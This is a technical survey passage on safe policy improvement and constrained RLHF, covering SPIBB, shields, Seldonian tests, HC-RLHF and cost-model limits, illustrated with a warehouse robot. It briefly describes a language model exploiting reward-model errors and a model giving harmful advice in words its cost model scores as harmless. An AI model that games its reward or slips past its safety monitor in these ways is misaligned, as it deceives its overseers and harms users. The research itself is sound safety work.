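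All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Logs from a quiet summer are little help in predicting how a policy will perform in December, when the aisles are full. Thomas and colleagues note that advertisers often retrain their policies every day because visitors' behaviour changes, and they warn that the guarantees are only approximate when the environment doesn't match the mathematical model. A wider margin doesn't solve this problem, because it allows only for random variation in the sample and the warehouse itself has changed.

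### Keeping the old behaviour where data are scarce

Testing a whole policy at once wastes information. The logs may contain strong evidence that the robot should change its route in one aisle and almost none about another. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method by Laroche and co-authors, treats each action in each state separately. If an action occurs in the data for that state fewer times than a threshold N, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the baseline. The algorithm then optimises the remaining probabilities using a model estimated from the data.

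Suppose the robot is at a junction with three exits, and the threshold is 5:

| Action | Baseline probability | Times in the data | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left aisle | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Right aisle | 0.3 | 25 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Ramp | 0.2 | 2 | 9 | 0.2 |

An ordinary algorithm would always take the ramp because the ramp's estimated value is 9, but that estimate is based on only two trips. SPIBB leaves the probability of taking the ramp at 0.2 and assigns the other 0.8 to the right aisle, the better of the two well-tested actions.

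By these estimates, the average value at the junction rises from 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.9 to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4. The gain of 0.5 doesn't depend on the ramp's value, since both policies take the ramp equally often. If the ramp's true value were −10, the average would rise from −0.9 to −0.4, still by 0.5. The ordinary algorithm's policy would earn −10. The new policy may still do badly at the junction, but no worse than the old one, as long as the estimates for the two aisles are about right.

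How close they have to be depends on the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ (zeta) below the baseline's, where

ζ = ( 4V / (1 − γ) ) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) )

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and V is the largest possible magnitude of the expected return. The full theorem also subtracts the improvement that the estimated model predicts. A higher threshold reduces the permitted loss but keeps more of the old policy.

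Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser variant, in which the new policy may take a rarely tested action less often than the baseline but not more often. If the ramp's estimated value were −5, the variant would stop using it, while the original would still take it a fifth of the time. There is no proof that the variant is safe, because two bad trips may be due to chance. In most of the experiments, it was still safer and performed better than the original, probably because the baseline tended to choose good actions, so the ones it rarely took were often bad.

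Their main test used a grid of 25 squares where the robot's moves sometimes go astray. They collected data and trained a policy 100,000 times, then averaged the returns of the worst 1% of the resulting policies. This CVaR across training runs measures how badly an update can turn out, whereas the CVaR of a single policy measures how badly an episode can. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced terrible policies, sometimes even from large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them. With a suitable threshold, SPIBB's worst policies were still at least as good as the baseline.

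Robust planning did even worse than ordinary learning on this grid. Its policies stayed in the middle and never went to the goal, because data were plentiful in the middle and the worst plausible case there was therefore mild. Planning for the worst case doesn't necessarily improve on a baseline. An algorithm could instead maximise the new policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline, but finding the optimal policy for that objective is NP-hard.

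SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets when the baseline was poor, because almost any change was then an improvement. When the baseline was close to the best possible policy, SPIBB and its variant were the only methods whose worst results were acceptable. A version for neural networks, which replaces exact counts with a measure of similarity, improved a simulated helicopter's policy in both the average run and the worst 10% of runs. It works in large problems, but the theorem doesn't cover approximate counts.

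SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, and a warehouse whose logs come from human drivers doesn't have them. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes showed that the algorithm can estimate these probabilities from the same data and still guarantee an improvement over the drivers, with little loss of performance. Simão also reduced the amount of data needed in problems where the state consists of several variables, each of which depends on only a few others. If the battery drains at the same rate in every aisle, for example, the algorithm can learn that rate once instead of separately for each location.

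### A faulty proof and its repair

A hard threshold treats an action with four examples very differently from one with five. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the threshold with a budget for each state. Changing an action's probability uses some of the budget, and uses more when the action is uncertain. If uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of examples, moving probability from the left aisle to the ramp uses about 2.4 times as much of the budget as moving it to the right aisle. The resulting Soft-SPIBB algorithms performed better than SPIBB on average and in the worst runs, and the paper presented them as provably safe.

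Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the proof relied on a false assumption about how much uncertainty can grow from one step to the next. The proof assumed that the average uncertainty about the next state and action was less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current state and action.

Their counterexample has a starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the starting state and n is 2, each final state has about 50 visits. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of visits, so it is about √2, or 1.41, times as large at a final state as at the starting state. With a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows it to be only 1.05 times as large. The problem arises whenever one action leads to several places that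 the robot can't reach any other way, as when a corridor opens into a hall. Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on randomly generated problems and found no case where it held with a discount factor above 0.6.

The repaired algorithm adds a second condition. In every state, the actions that the new policy prefers must have earned at least as much on average in the recorded episodes as the baseline's mix of actions. With this condition, the expected return provably falls by at most εG/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where ε is the budget and G is the largest possible size of a return. The repaired algorithm performed almost as well as the original.

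### How much data the bounds need

Scholl and colleagues then checked whether any of these guarantees are useful in practice. In their test problem, a boat on a river earns more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The problem has 25 states and 5 actions, and returns lie between 0 and 80. The baseline policy has an expected return of 29.5, and the best possible is 43.1.

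They asked for a guarantee that the return would fall by at most 8 points, which is more than a quarter of the baseline's return. For SPIBB, they calculated that the data must contain 1,832,114 examples of an action in a state before the new policy may change that action's probability there. This figure is slightly too low because it corresponds to δ = 0.95 instead of the intended δ = 0.05, which gives about 2.07 million. A boat on a five-by-five grid has 125 combinations of state and action, so revising its whole policy would require more than 250 million recorded steps.

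When Scholl and colleagues tuned SPIBB for performance on the same problem, the best threshold was 7. With that threshold, the formula allows a loss of more than 4,000 points, even though returns can't exceed 80. SPIBB's good experimental results are evidence that the method works, but the theorem doesn't explain them, and a team that uses a threshold of 7 shouldn't call its result guaranteed.

The repaired algorithm can give a meaningful bound with less data. Scholl and colleagues compared it with DUIPI, an older method that estimates the uncertainty in each action's value and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty. The table shows the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The repaired algorithm's guaranteed minimum was always 21.5.

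| Recorded steps | Repaired algorithm | Repaired algorithm with a tighter error estimate | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The tighter error estimate accounts for how much the returns vary, so it needs fewer examples when they vary little. With 500,000 steps, DUIPI's bound is well above the baseline, so it certifies an improvement rather than just a limited loss. But this bound assumes that the uncertainty is normally distributed and ignores correlations between the estimates, so it isn't a strict guarantee. All the bounds held in every run, which suggests they are looser than necessary.

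### Getting more from the same data

Offline algorithms can't collect more data, so researchers have recently tried to learn more from each example. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses the fact that the same unknown probability often appears in many places. If a robot's wheels slip equally often everywhere on a concrete floor, five braking attempts at each of 40 locations amount to 200 examples of the same event. SPIBB with a threshold of 200 examples wouldn't change the robot's behaviour at any of these locations, but a version that pools the examples could change it at all of them.

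They also prune any action whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of another action, because the robot needs no data about it. In tests on five small problems, with 1,024 repetitions each, pooling and pruning each reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude. A more thorough form of pruning was impractical because a program ran for six hours to check one action in one state.

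Pooling also spreads mistakes. If the 200 examples include too few slips, the robot brakes too late at all 40 locations. In three of the problems, some runs ended below the baseline, and the drops were larger with pooling than without it. Every drop stayed within the permitted loss, but in one problem, a simulated taxi, the permitted loss was about 2,895 points, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety. A higher threshold made the drops smaller and kept most of the reduction in data needed. The method also depends on the designers being right that the locations share the same probability. An oily patch on the concrete would make the pooled estimate wrong there, however many examples went into it.

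Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let the new policy leave some decisions to the baseline. They study single choices between two options, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the policy that does best on part of the training data, along with others that do nearly as well.
2. Abstain in cases where a near-best policy disagrees with the best one, and let the baseline decide there.
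3. Test the combined policy against the baseline on separate data, and adopt it if the lower bound on the improvement is above zero.

A small bonus for abstaining controls how often the policy abstains. The algorithm tries several bonuses in turn and adopts the first policy that passes the test. To allow for the repeated tests, it divides δ among them, so with five bonuses and δ = 0.05, each test has at most a 1% chance of passing a bad policy.

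In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the algorithm chose a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more examples, it found improvements more often than earlier methods, including Thomas and colleagues', and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer examples, testing the policy that looked best worked better. The experiments used synthetic data and one-step decisions, whereas a robot's choices also affect which states it reaches later. Even if the robot abstains at one junction, the change can still affect the rest of its route.

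### Small steps during online learning

An agent that learns online can collect new data after every update, so it doesn't have to justify a large change all at once. In 2002, Kakade and Langford introduced conservative policy iteration, which mixes a little of a better-looking policy into the current one:

π_new = (1 − α) · π_old + α · π_candidate

With α = 0.05, the robot follows the candidate in one decision out of twenty. The predicted gain grows in proportion to α. The prediction assumes that the robot keeps visiting the same states as before, and the possible error from this assumption grows with α². The change in expected return is therefore at least

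g·α − c·α²

where g is the predicted gain from a full switch and c depends on the discount factor and on how much a single action can matter. If g is 10 and c is 100, a step of 0.05 guarantees an improvement of 0.25. A step of 0.1 guarantees only that the return won't fall, and a full switch could lower it by as much as 90. Many small steps can therefore reach a policy that would have been too risky to adopt directly.

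The guarantee holds only if the agent can estimate g accurately, which takes a lot of data. Laroche and colleagues point out that the method also assumes the agent can restart the environment in states of its choosing, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a warehouse. Thomas and colleagues compared conservative policy iteration with their own method on a grid of 16 squares. Their method improved the policy within 1,400 episodes, while conservative policy iteration needed more than that to make its first change. They add that Kakade and Langford's analysis was meant to explain how such algorithms scale, not to provide a practical safety guarantee.

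Trust-region methods such as TRPO apply the same idea to neural networks. They limit the average difference between the old and new action probabilities instead of mixing two policies. Constrained Policy Optimization, which uses this limit to control costs, also limits how far the return can fall in one update. That bound can be as loose as the one on costs, and a training run can include thousands of updates, so the return could still fall a long way over the whole run. PPO replaces the explicit limit with a simpler rule that only discourages large changes. Jabs and colleagues' two-legged walker, whose return varied so widely after single updates, learned with PPO.

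DeepSPI, an algorithm from 2025, connects these online methods with safe policy improvement. The agent learns a model of its environment and a compact description of each state while it improves its policy. The accompanying theory shows that updates that stay close to the current policy lead to steady improvement, provided that the model predicts rewards and transitions well. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI matched or exceeded PPO. A bad update does little harm in Atari, where the agent can play another game, but a company that uses robots would still want to check that the final policy meets a minimum level of performance before it replaces the old one. The company would also want to test the policy separately for collisions, because a baseline with good returns may itself be unsafe.

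## Securing both kinds of safety in one policy

Suppose the warehouse's current policy takes the robot across the staff walkway on one shift in ten. Safe policy improvement can guarantee that a new policy will deliver about as many crates as the current one, or more, but the new policy may cross the walkway just as often, or even on every shift. Galesloot and colleagues raise this objection against SPIBB in particular. SPIBB copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever data are scarce, so it also copies any dangerous behavior the baseline shows there.

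### A shield built from the logs

Galesloot and colleagues combine SPIBB with a shield. Most shields need a model of the environment, but theirs comes from the same logs as the new policy. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the probability of every transition from the logs and put an interval around each estimate.
2. For each action in each state, find the lowest chance of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one. "Lowest" means over all the probabilities in the intervals, assuming that the robot acts as safely as it can after this action.
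3. Remove every action whose worst-case chance of failure reaches a threshold θ.
4. Correct the baseline by sharing the probability of the removed actions equally among the remaining ones.
5. Run SPIBB from the corrected baseline, using only the remaining actions.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the width of each interval, with the permitted chance of error divided among all the transitions. If the warehouse has 1,000 possible transitions and the team accepts a 10% chance that at least one interval is wrong, the margin on each side of an estimate is 0.22 after 100 examples and 0.022 after 10,000.

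At one junction, the baseline takes the left aisle with probability 0.5, the right aisle with probability 0.3 and a shortcut over the walkway with probability 0.2. The shield removes the shortcut and splits its probability equally between the aisles, which gives 0.6 for the left and 0.4 for the right. If both aisles have enough examples and the right one has the higher estimated value, the final policy always takes the right aisle. If the left aisle has too few examples, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

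Without the shield, SPIBB would keep the probability of taking the shortcut at 0.2 if the logs contained only a few trips over it. If the logs contained plenty of trips on all three routes and the shortcut earned the most, the new policy would cross the walkway every time.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems: randomly generated networks of states with traps, the boat above the waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a simplified Pacman with about 118,000 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst ten. They also built a shielded version of DUIPI, an algorithm that penalises uncertain actions.

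The shield helped most when data were scarce, and it generally improved the worst runs more than the average. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run at every size of data set. On the frozen lake, policies trained on small data sets didn't reach the goal with or without the shield, but the shielded policies avoided the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods had similar returns.

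The evidence about harm is indirect because Galesloot and colleagues infer it from the return. In all four problems, only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a policy with a negative expected return must sometimes enter one. But a policy with a positive expected return may enter them too, if it reaches the goal often enough to offset the penalty. This penalty also helps explain why the shield raised returns, since the shield removed actions that lowered them. The warehouse robot receives no penalty for crossing the walkway, so the same shield would probably reduce its deliveries.

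### Limits of the shielded method

The team has to mark the unsafe states and know which transitions are possible, although it doesn't need to know how likely they are. If nobody realises that the robot can slide off the ramp onto the walkway, the model gives that event a probability of zero, and no amount of data will correct it.

The guarantee also depends on every state having at least one action that passes the threshold. With little data, the intervals may be so wide that none does. Because the robot still has to act, the algorithm then allows the action that comes closest to passing, along with any others that are nearly as good. The team's guarantee no longer holds at that junction.

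A more serious gap comes from judging each action separately. Suppose θ is 20% and the robot's route has ten wet patches, each with a dry detour around it. Driving through a patch carries a 10% risk of sliding onto the walkway. At every patch, the remaining risk is 10% if the robot takes all the later detours, which is below θ, so the shield allows it to drive through. A policy that drives through all ten slides onto the walkway in about 65% of episodes. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable, whereas the shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give each episode a risk budget that earlier risks use up.

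The guarantee about returns also has a weak point, because it compares the new policy with the corrected baseline. If the old policy delivered 40 crates a shift using the shortcut and the corrected one delivers 34, the new policy only has to come close to 34. A manager who reads "safe policy improvement" could reasonably expect 40. The team can avoid this surprise by estimating the corrected baseline's return before agreeing to the method.

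Each guarantee also has its own chance of failing. If the guarantees about harm and returns each hold with 90% probability, the probability that both hold is at least 80%.

### A statistical test for any stated harm

A shield suits harms that a designer can attach to particular states, such as standing on the walkway. Other harms show up only over a whole episode, such as a patient's blood sugar being low for too much of the day. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework for any harm that the user can measure. They call algorithms that follow it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. If a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

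P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when a policy is unacceptable.

Thomas and colleagues observe that earlier methods for safe policy improvement fit this framework but guard against only one kind of undesirable behaviour, a fall in the main objective. A Seldonian algorithm can take several requirements, each with its own δ. The warehouse could define g₁ as the share of shifts with a crossing minus 1%, and g₂ as the current policy's expected return minus the new one's. A policy that passes both tests will probably result in crossings on at most 1% of shifts and an expected return at least as high as the current policy's.

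The procedure is the same one Thomas had used for returns, except that the held-back data are now used to compute an upper bound on each g. If any bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a policy. This answer is acceptable under the framework, but the warehouse still needs a policy to run the next morning, and its fallback may be one that still crosses the walkway on one shift in ten.

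Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before a meal. The harm to avoid was low blood sugar, and the penalties were especially large for dangerously low levels. A standard algorithm whose reward penalized low blood sugar still often proposed policies that made it more common, because some policies looked good only by luck. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

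The reinforcement learning algorithm in that experiment limits harm relative to the initial policy, so the unsafe-baseline objection applies to it too. A patient whose original treatment causes frequent low blood sugar gets a guarantee that the new treatment probably won't cause it more often. A doctor would need an absolute limit on its frequency to certify the treatment as safe. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't prevent behaviour the user never thought of.

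### No worse on any objective

Seldonian tests judge the whole policy at once, which wastes data for the same reason that it does with returns. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, apply several requirements state by state. Their method treats deliveries, crossings and anything else the team measures as separate reward signals, with harms as negative rewards. The new policy must satisfy

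P( J_k(π_new) ≥ J_k(π_baseline) − ζ for every k ) ≥ 1 − δ

where J_k is the expected return for signal k and ζ is the permitted loss. The team also gives each signal a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum among the policies that qualify. If the team picks bad weights, it may miss an improvement, but no signal should fall by more than ζ.

In every state, the new policy may differ only slightly from the baseline where data are scarce, and its estimated value must be at least as high as the baseline's for each signal. Suppose the baseline picks the left and right aisles equally often, and the left one is faster but riskier. Shifting left would increase the estimated harm and shifting right would reduce deliveries, so the algorithm changes nothing. It would start using a third route if that route were both faster and safer than the baseline's mixture. Scholl and colleagues later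 used a similar condition to repair the proof of Soft-SPIBB.

Satija and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid pits. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either objective, and the permitted failure rate was 10%. Maximising a weighted sum without the extra conditions failed often, however much data the algorithm had. Multi-objective SPIBB kept the failure rate under 10% as long as it had to stay close to the baseline in uncertain states.

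They also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The agent chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One signal was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The other penalised treatments given fewer than ten times in the training data to patients in a similar condition.

| Policy | Estimated survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
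|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Trained for survival only, no conditions | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, weight on survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The policy trained only for survival has the best survival score, but 97.7 out of 100 is hard to believe for sepsis patients. The score is an estimate from old records, and such estimates are least reliable for a policy that often departs from what clinicians did. In 722 of the model's 750 states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors. The survival-only policy recommended them in 562 of those states, compared with 93 for multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights. Satija and colleagues warn that none of these policies is ready for hospital use.

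Rarity is also a rough proxy for danger, because an unusual treatment may be the right one. When Satija and colleagues removed from the training data every treatment with fewer than 100 examples, the survival-only policy's score fell to 11.3. Their method, which used a separate penalty for those treatments, scored 86.8.

The method can also enforce an absolute limit if the data are good enough. Suppose the baseline crosses the walkway on 10% of shifts, the new policy's estimated rate is 9.5 percentage points lower, and the margin for error is 2 points. The team can then guarantee a rate of at most 2.5%. The policy would pass a limit of 5%, but with a limit of 1% the method would return "no solution found". This answers the unsafe-baseline objection, since the baseline now serves only as a reference point for the estimate.

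### Language models with a reward and a cost

Developers of language models face the same two requirements. They usually train a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. RLHF treats a whole response as a single action, so its reward is also the return.

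One reward can't represent both helpfulness and harmlessness well. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had crowdworkers rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers also marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

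The language model then learns to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, with a Lagrange multiplier as the adjustable weight on harm. Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero. They switched to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every possible response.

Limiting only the average cost makes the requirement much weaker. If 95 responses have a cost of −2 and five have a cost of 30, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in twenty is very harmful. A model that refuses every request also meets the limit, so the incentive to answer comes only from the reward.

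Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Between rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the prompt set. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images and reports a better balance between helpfulness and safety than ordinary RLHF.

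### Staying close to a reference model

Safe RLHF also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version that existed before reinforcement learning. For each response, training replaces the reward r with

r − β · log( π_new(response) / π_ref(response) )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With β = 0.1, a response that the new model gives ten times as often as the reference loses 0.23 points.

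This penalty helps make performance dependable. Without it, a model trained to maximize the reward model's score can exploit errors in that score and produce worse text. Like SPIBB, the penalty keeps the new policy close to behaviour that people have already seen, but it doesn't set a minimum return.

It can also preserve harm. In a later experiment with a reference model of this kind, the cost model rated only 55% of the reference's responses to a set of risky prompts as safe. Staying close to such a reference means staying close to a policy that often gives harmful answers. A formula in Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, makes the problem precise. For a given multiplier λ, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

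π_ref(y) · exp( (r(y) − λ·c(y)) / β )

where c is the cost. The exponential is never zero, so the best policy can still give every response that the reference model can give. Suppose the reference answers a dangerous question harmfully 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, the refusal scores 5 points more after the penalty for harm, and β = 1. The chance of a harmful answer falls to about 0.07%. A service that received a million such questions would still give about 750 harmful answers, whereas a shield would remove the response altogether if it could recognise it.

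When the reference model is already safe, staying close to it also protects against harm. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) studies training with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. It derives upper bounds on how much safety can deteriorate under a KL constraint, and proves that under certain conditions safety does not deteriorate if it is statistically independent of the reward. Independence is plausible for maths problems but fails for requests like the one about the serial killer, where what makes the most helpful answer helpful also makes it harmful.

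Developers can also use the formula to apply a cost limit without retraining the model. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, uses a small set of prompts to find the λ at which the average cost meets the limit. For each user prompt, the model drafts several responses and the system returns the one with the highest r − λ·c. To change the limit, developers only need to recalculate λ. LARA's results came close to those of methods that retrain the model, but λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the ones used to find it. The expected-cost reasoning also applies only to choices between complete responses, so LARA is a heuristic when it steers the model word by word.

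### A held-out test of harm

Safe RLHF tries to meet its cost limit but gives no guarantee that the trained model does. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian test. Philip Thomas is one of the authors. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
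2. Train the model to maximise reward under a stricter limit than necessary: the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the threshold τ.
3. Let the trained model answer the test prompts, and compute an upper bound on its average cost.
4. Release the model if the bound is at or below τ. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The stricter limit in training makes the model more likely to pass, because a model tuned repeatedly on the same prompts tends to look safer on them than it is. The test uses the bound

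average cost + t · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on the confidence level. Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 10, τ is 0 and the developers want 90% confidence, so t is about 1.28. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound is −0.10 and the model passes. With 1,000, the bound is 0.11 and the same model fails.

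Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. When HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both gave safe responses, HC-RLHF's response had the higher reward in 70% of cases for the LLaMA model and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' LLaMA responses on 100 new prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF's response for helpfulness 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times. The harmlessness result is only borderline evidence of a real difference, since a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in twenty.

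They also ran the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. Thirty successes are just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the cautious training step than for the test.

In another experiment, they lowered the threshold from 0 to −12 in five steps, with a single training run at each. HC-RLHF met every threshold, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. A developer using Safe RLHF would have needed a separate test to discover this.

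The certificate covers only harm. HC-RLHF maximises the reward but doesn't test it, so a model could pass while being less helpful than the one it replaces. The Seldonian framework allows a second test on the reward, and a company that needs both kinds of safety should add one. The guarantee is approximate because the bound comes from Student's t-test, and it holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. The certificate therefore doesn't cover prompts chosen to get harmful answers.

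### Limits on more than the average

Researchers have since tried to control the worst responses as well as the average. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that, after fine-tuning, a model can stay within a limit on average deterioration and still get worse on a substantial share of safety prompts. The paper studies supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, but the same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning.

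*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Ideally, the new model would have a lower cost at every quantile. For example, its median response would be less harmful than the reference's median, and its worst 1% less harmful than the reference's worst 1%. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

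Their algorithm, RAD, enforces a weaker condition. It adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model is better and requires the total to reach a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments. Quantiles where the new model is worse don't reduce the total. If the new model lowers the cost by 12 for the best 90% of responses and raises it by 5 for the worst 10%, the total is 10.8 and the model qualifies. Chittepu and colleagues report that these increases in cost usually shrink towards zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't rule them out. Developers can also give some quantiles more weight. Putting all the weight on the highest costs targets the CVaR of cost.

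They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, three times each. The table shows four of the weightings. The second column comes from the cost model used in training. The last two columns come from GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of responses to HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Ties were allowed.

| Model | Responses the cost model rated safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
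|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, weight on a single quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

Limiting the whole distribution with equal weights worked no better than limiting the average. Putting more weight on the worst responses helped, but the advantage on HarmBench was small, and with CVaR weights it was well within the variation between training runs. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and usually a lower reward. The developer of a medical assistant might be more willing than the developer of a general one to accept these drawbacks in return for fewer very harmful answers.

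The same idea works for helpfulness. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF, which maximises the average reward of the lowest-scoring share of responses. This makes performance more dependable because useless answers become rarer. It reduces harm only if the reward model gives harmful answers low scores.

### Harm as a learned model scores it

All these limits apply to a learned cost model's output, which can be wrong. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. In one test, a writer asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response was that this is impossible without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model scored this response as unsafe, at 0.80. Harmful advice in harmless-sounding words can also get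 a low cost, which is the more dangerous error.

Part of the problem comes from training the cost model on comparisons, which require it to give one response a higher cost than the other even when both are harmless. Five responses to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the gap widens with more responses. Pandit and colleagues construct an example where the comparisons cause the model to score a safe response as unsafe.

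HC-RLHF's cost model has a different weakness, because it learns from comparisons alone. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so adding 100 to every cost would fit the data equally well. A cost of zero therefore doesn't mark the border between safe and harmful responses, although the experiments treat it that way. A certificate that the average cost is below zero is hard to interpret unless someone has checked what kind of response has a cost of zero.

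Pandit and colleagues train their cost model only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and report that it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. They also replace the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, which avoids the usual problem with fixed penalties. In the earlier example of a fast policy that scrapes shelves and a slow one that doesn't, an ordinary penalty of 3 points per scrape makes the slow policy the best choice. If the penalty applies only to scrapes above the limit of 0.5, the best choice is the correct mixture of the two, with an average return of 7.

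Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between −R and R, a penalty weight of at least R/ε keeps the best policy's average cost within ε of the limit. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this guarantee requires a weight of at least 100. They use a moderate weight in their experiments and don't calculate R, so they haven't shown that the guarantee holds for the models they tested. Human evaluators preferred those models' responses in about 60% of comparisons. Despite the word "certifiable", the limit applies to the average cost, and they say explicitly that they don't enforce it for each response.

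A better cost model reduces these errors, but the confidence level doesn't account for them. When HC-RLHF certifies a model with 90% confidence, the remaining 10% allows for an unlucky sample of test prompts. If the language model has learned to give harmful advice in words that the cost model rates as harmless, a larger test set will only make the developers more confident that the language model is safe when it isn't.

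## Testing a trained policy for each kind of safety

The person who approves the warehouse robot's new policy can test it by running it and counting the outcomes, even without knowing anything about its algorithm or training data. The test needs episodes that weren't used to choose the policy, just as HC-RLHF needs held-out prompts.

### What to record about violations

A report on bad outcomes should give the number of violations and the number of episodes, with separate figures for training and use, because a robot that crossed the staff walkway 400 times in a simulator but never on the real floor may be acceptable, while one that crossed it four times on the real floor last month is not. The report should also give the share of episodes with at least one violation, which can't be calculated from the total.

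A test should report severity separately. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average is a poor guide to the worst. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. On this measure, an agent that makes a minor billing error in 4% of tasks has the same risk score, 0.01, as one that destroys a customer's records in 1% of tasks. A list of the violations, with the worst described in full, would show the difference.

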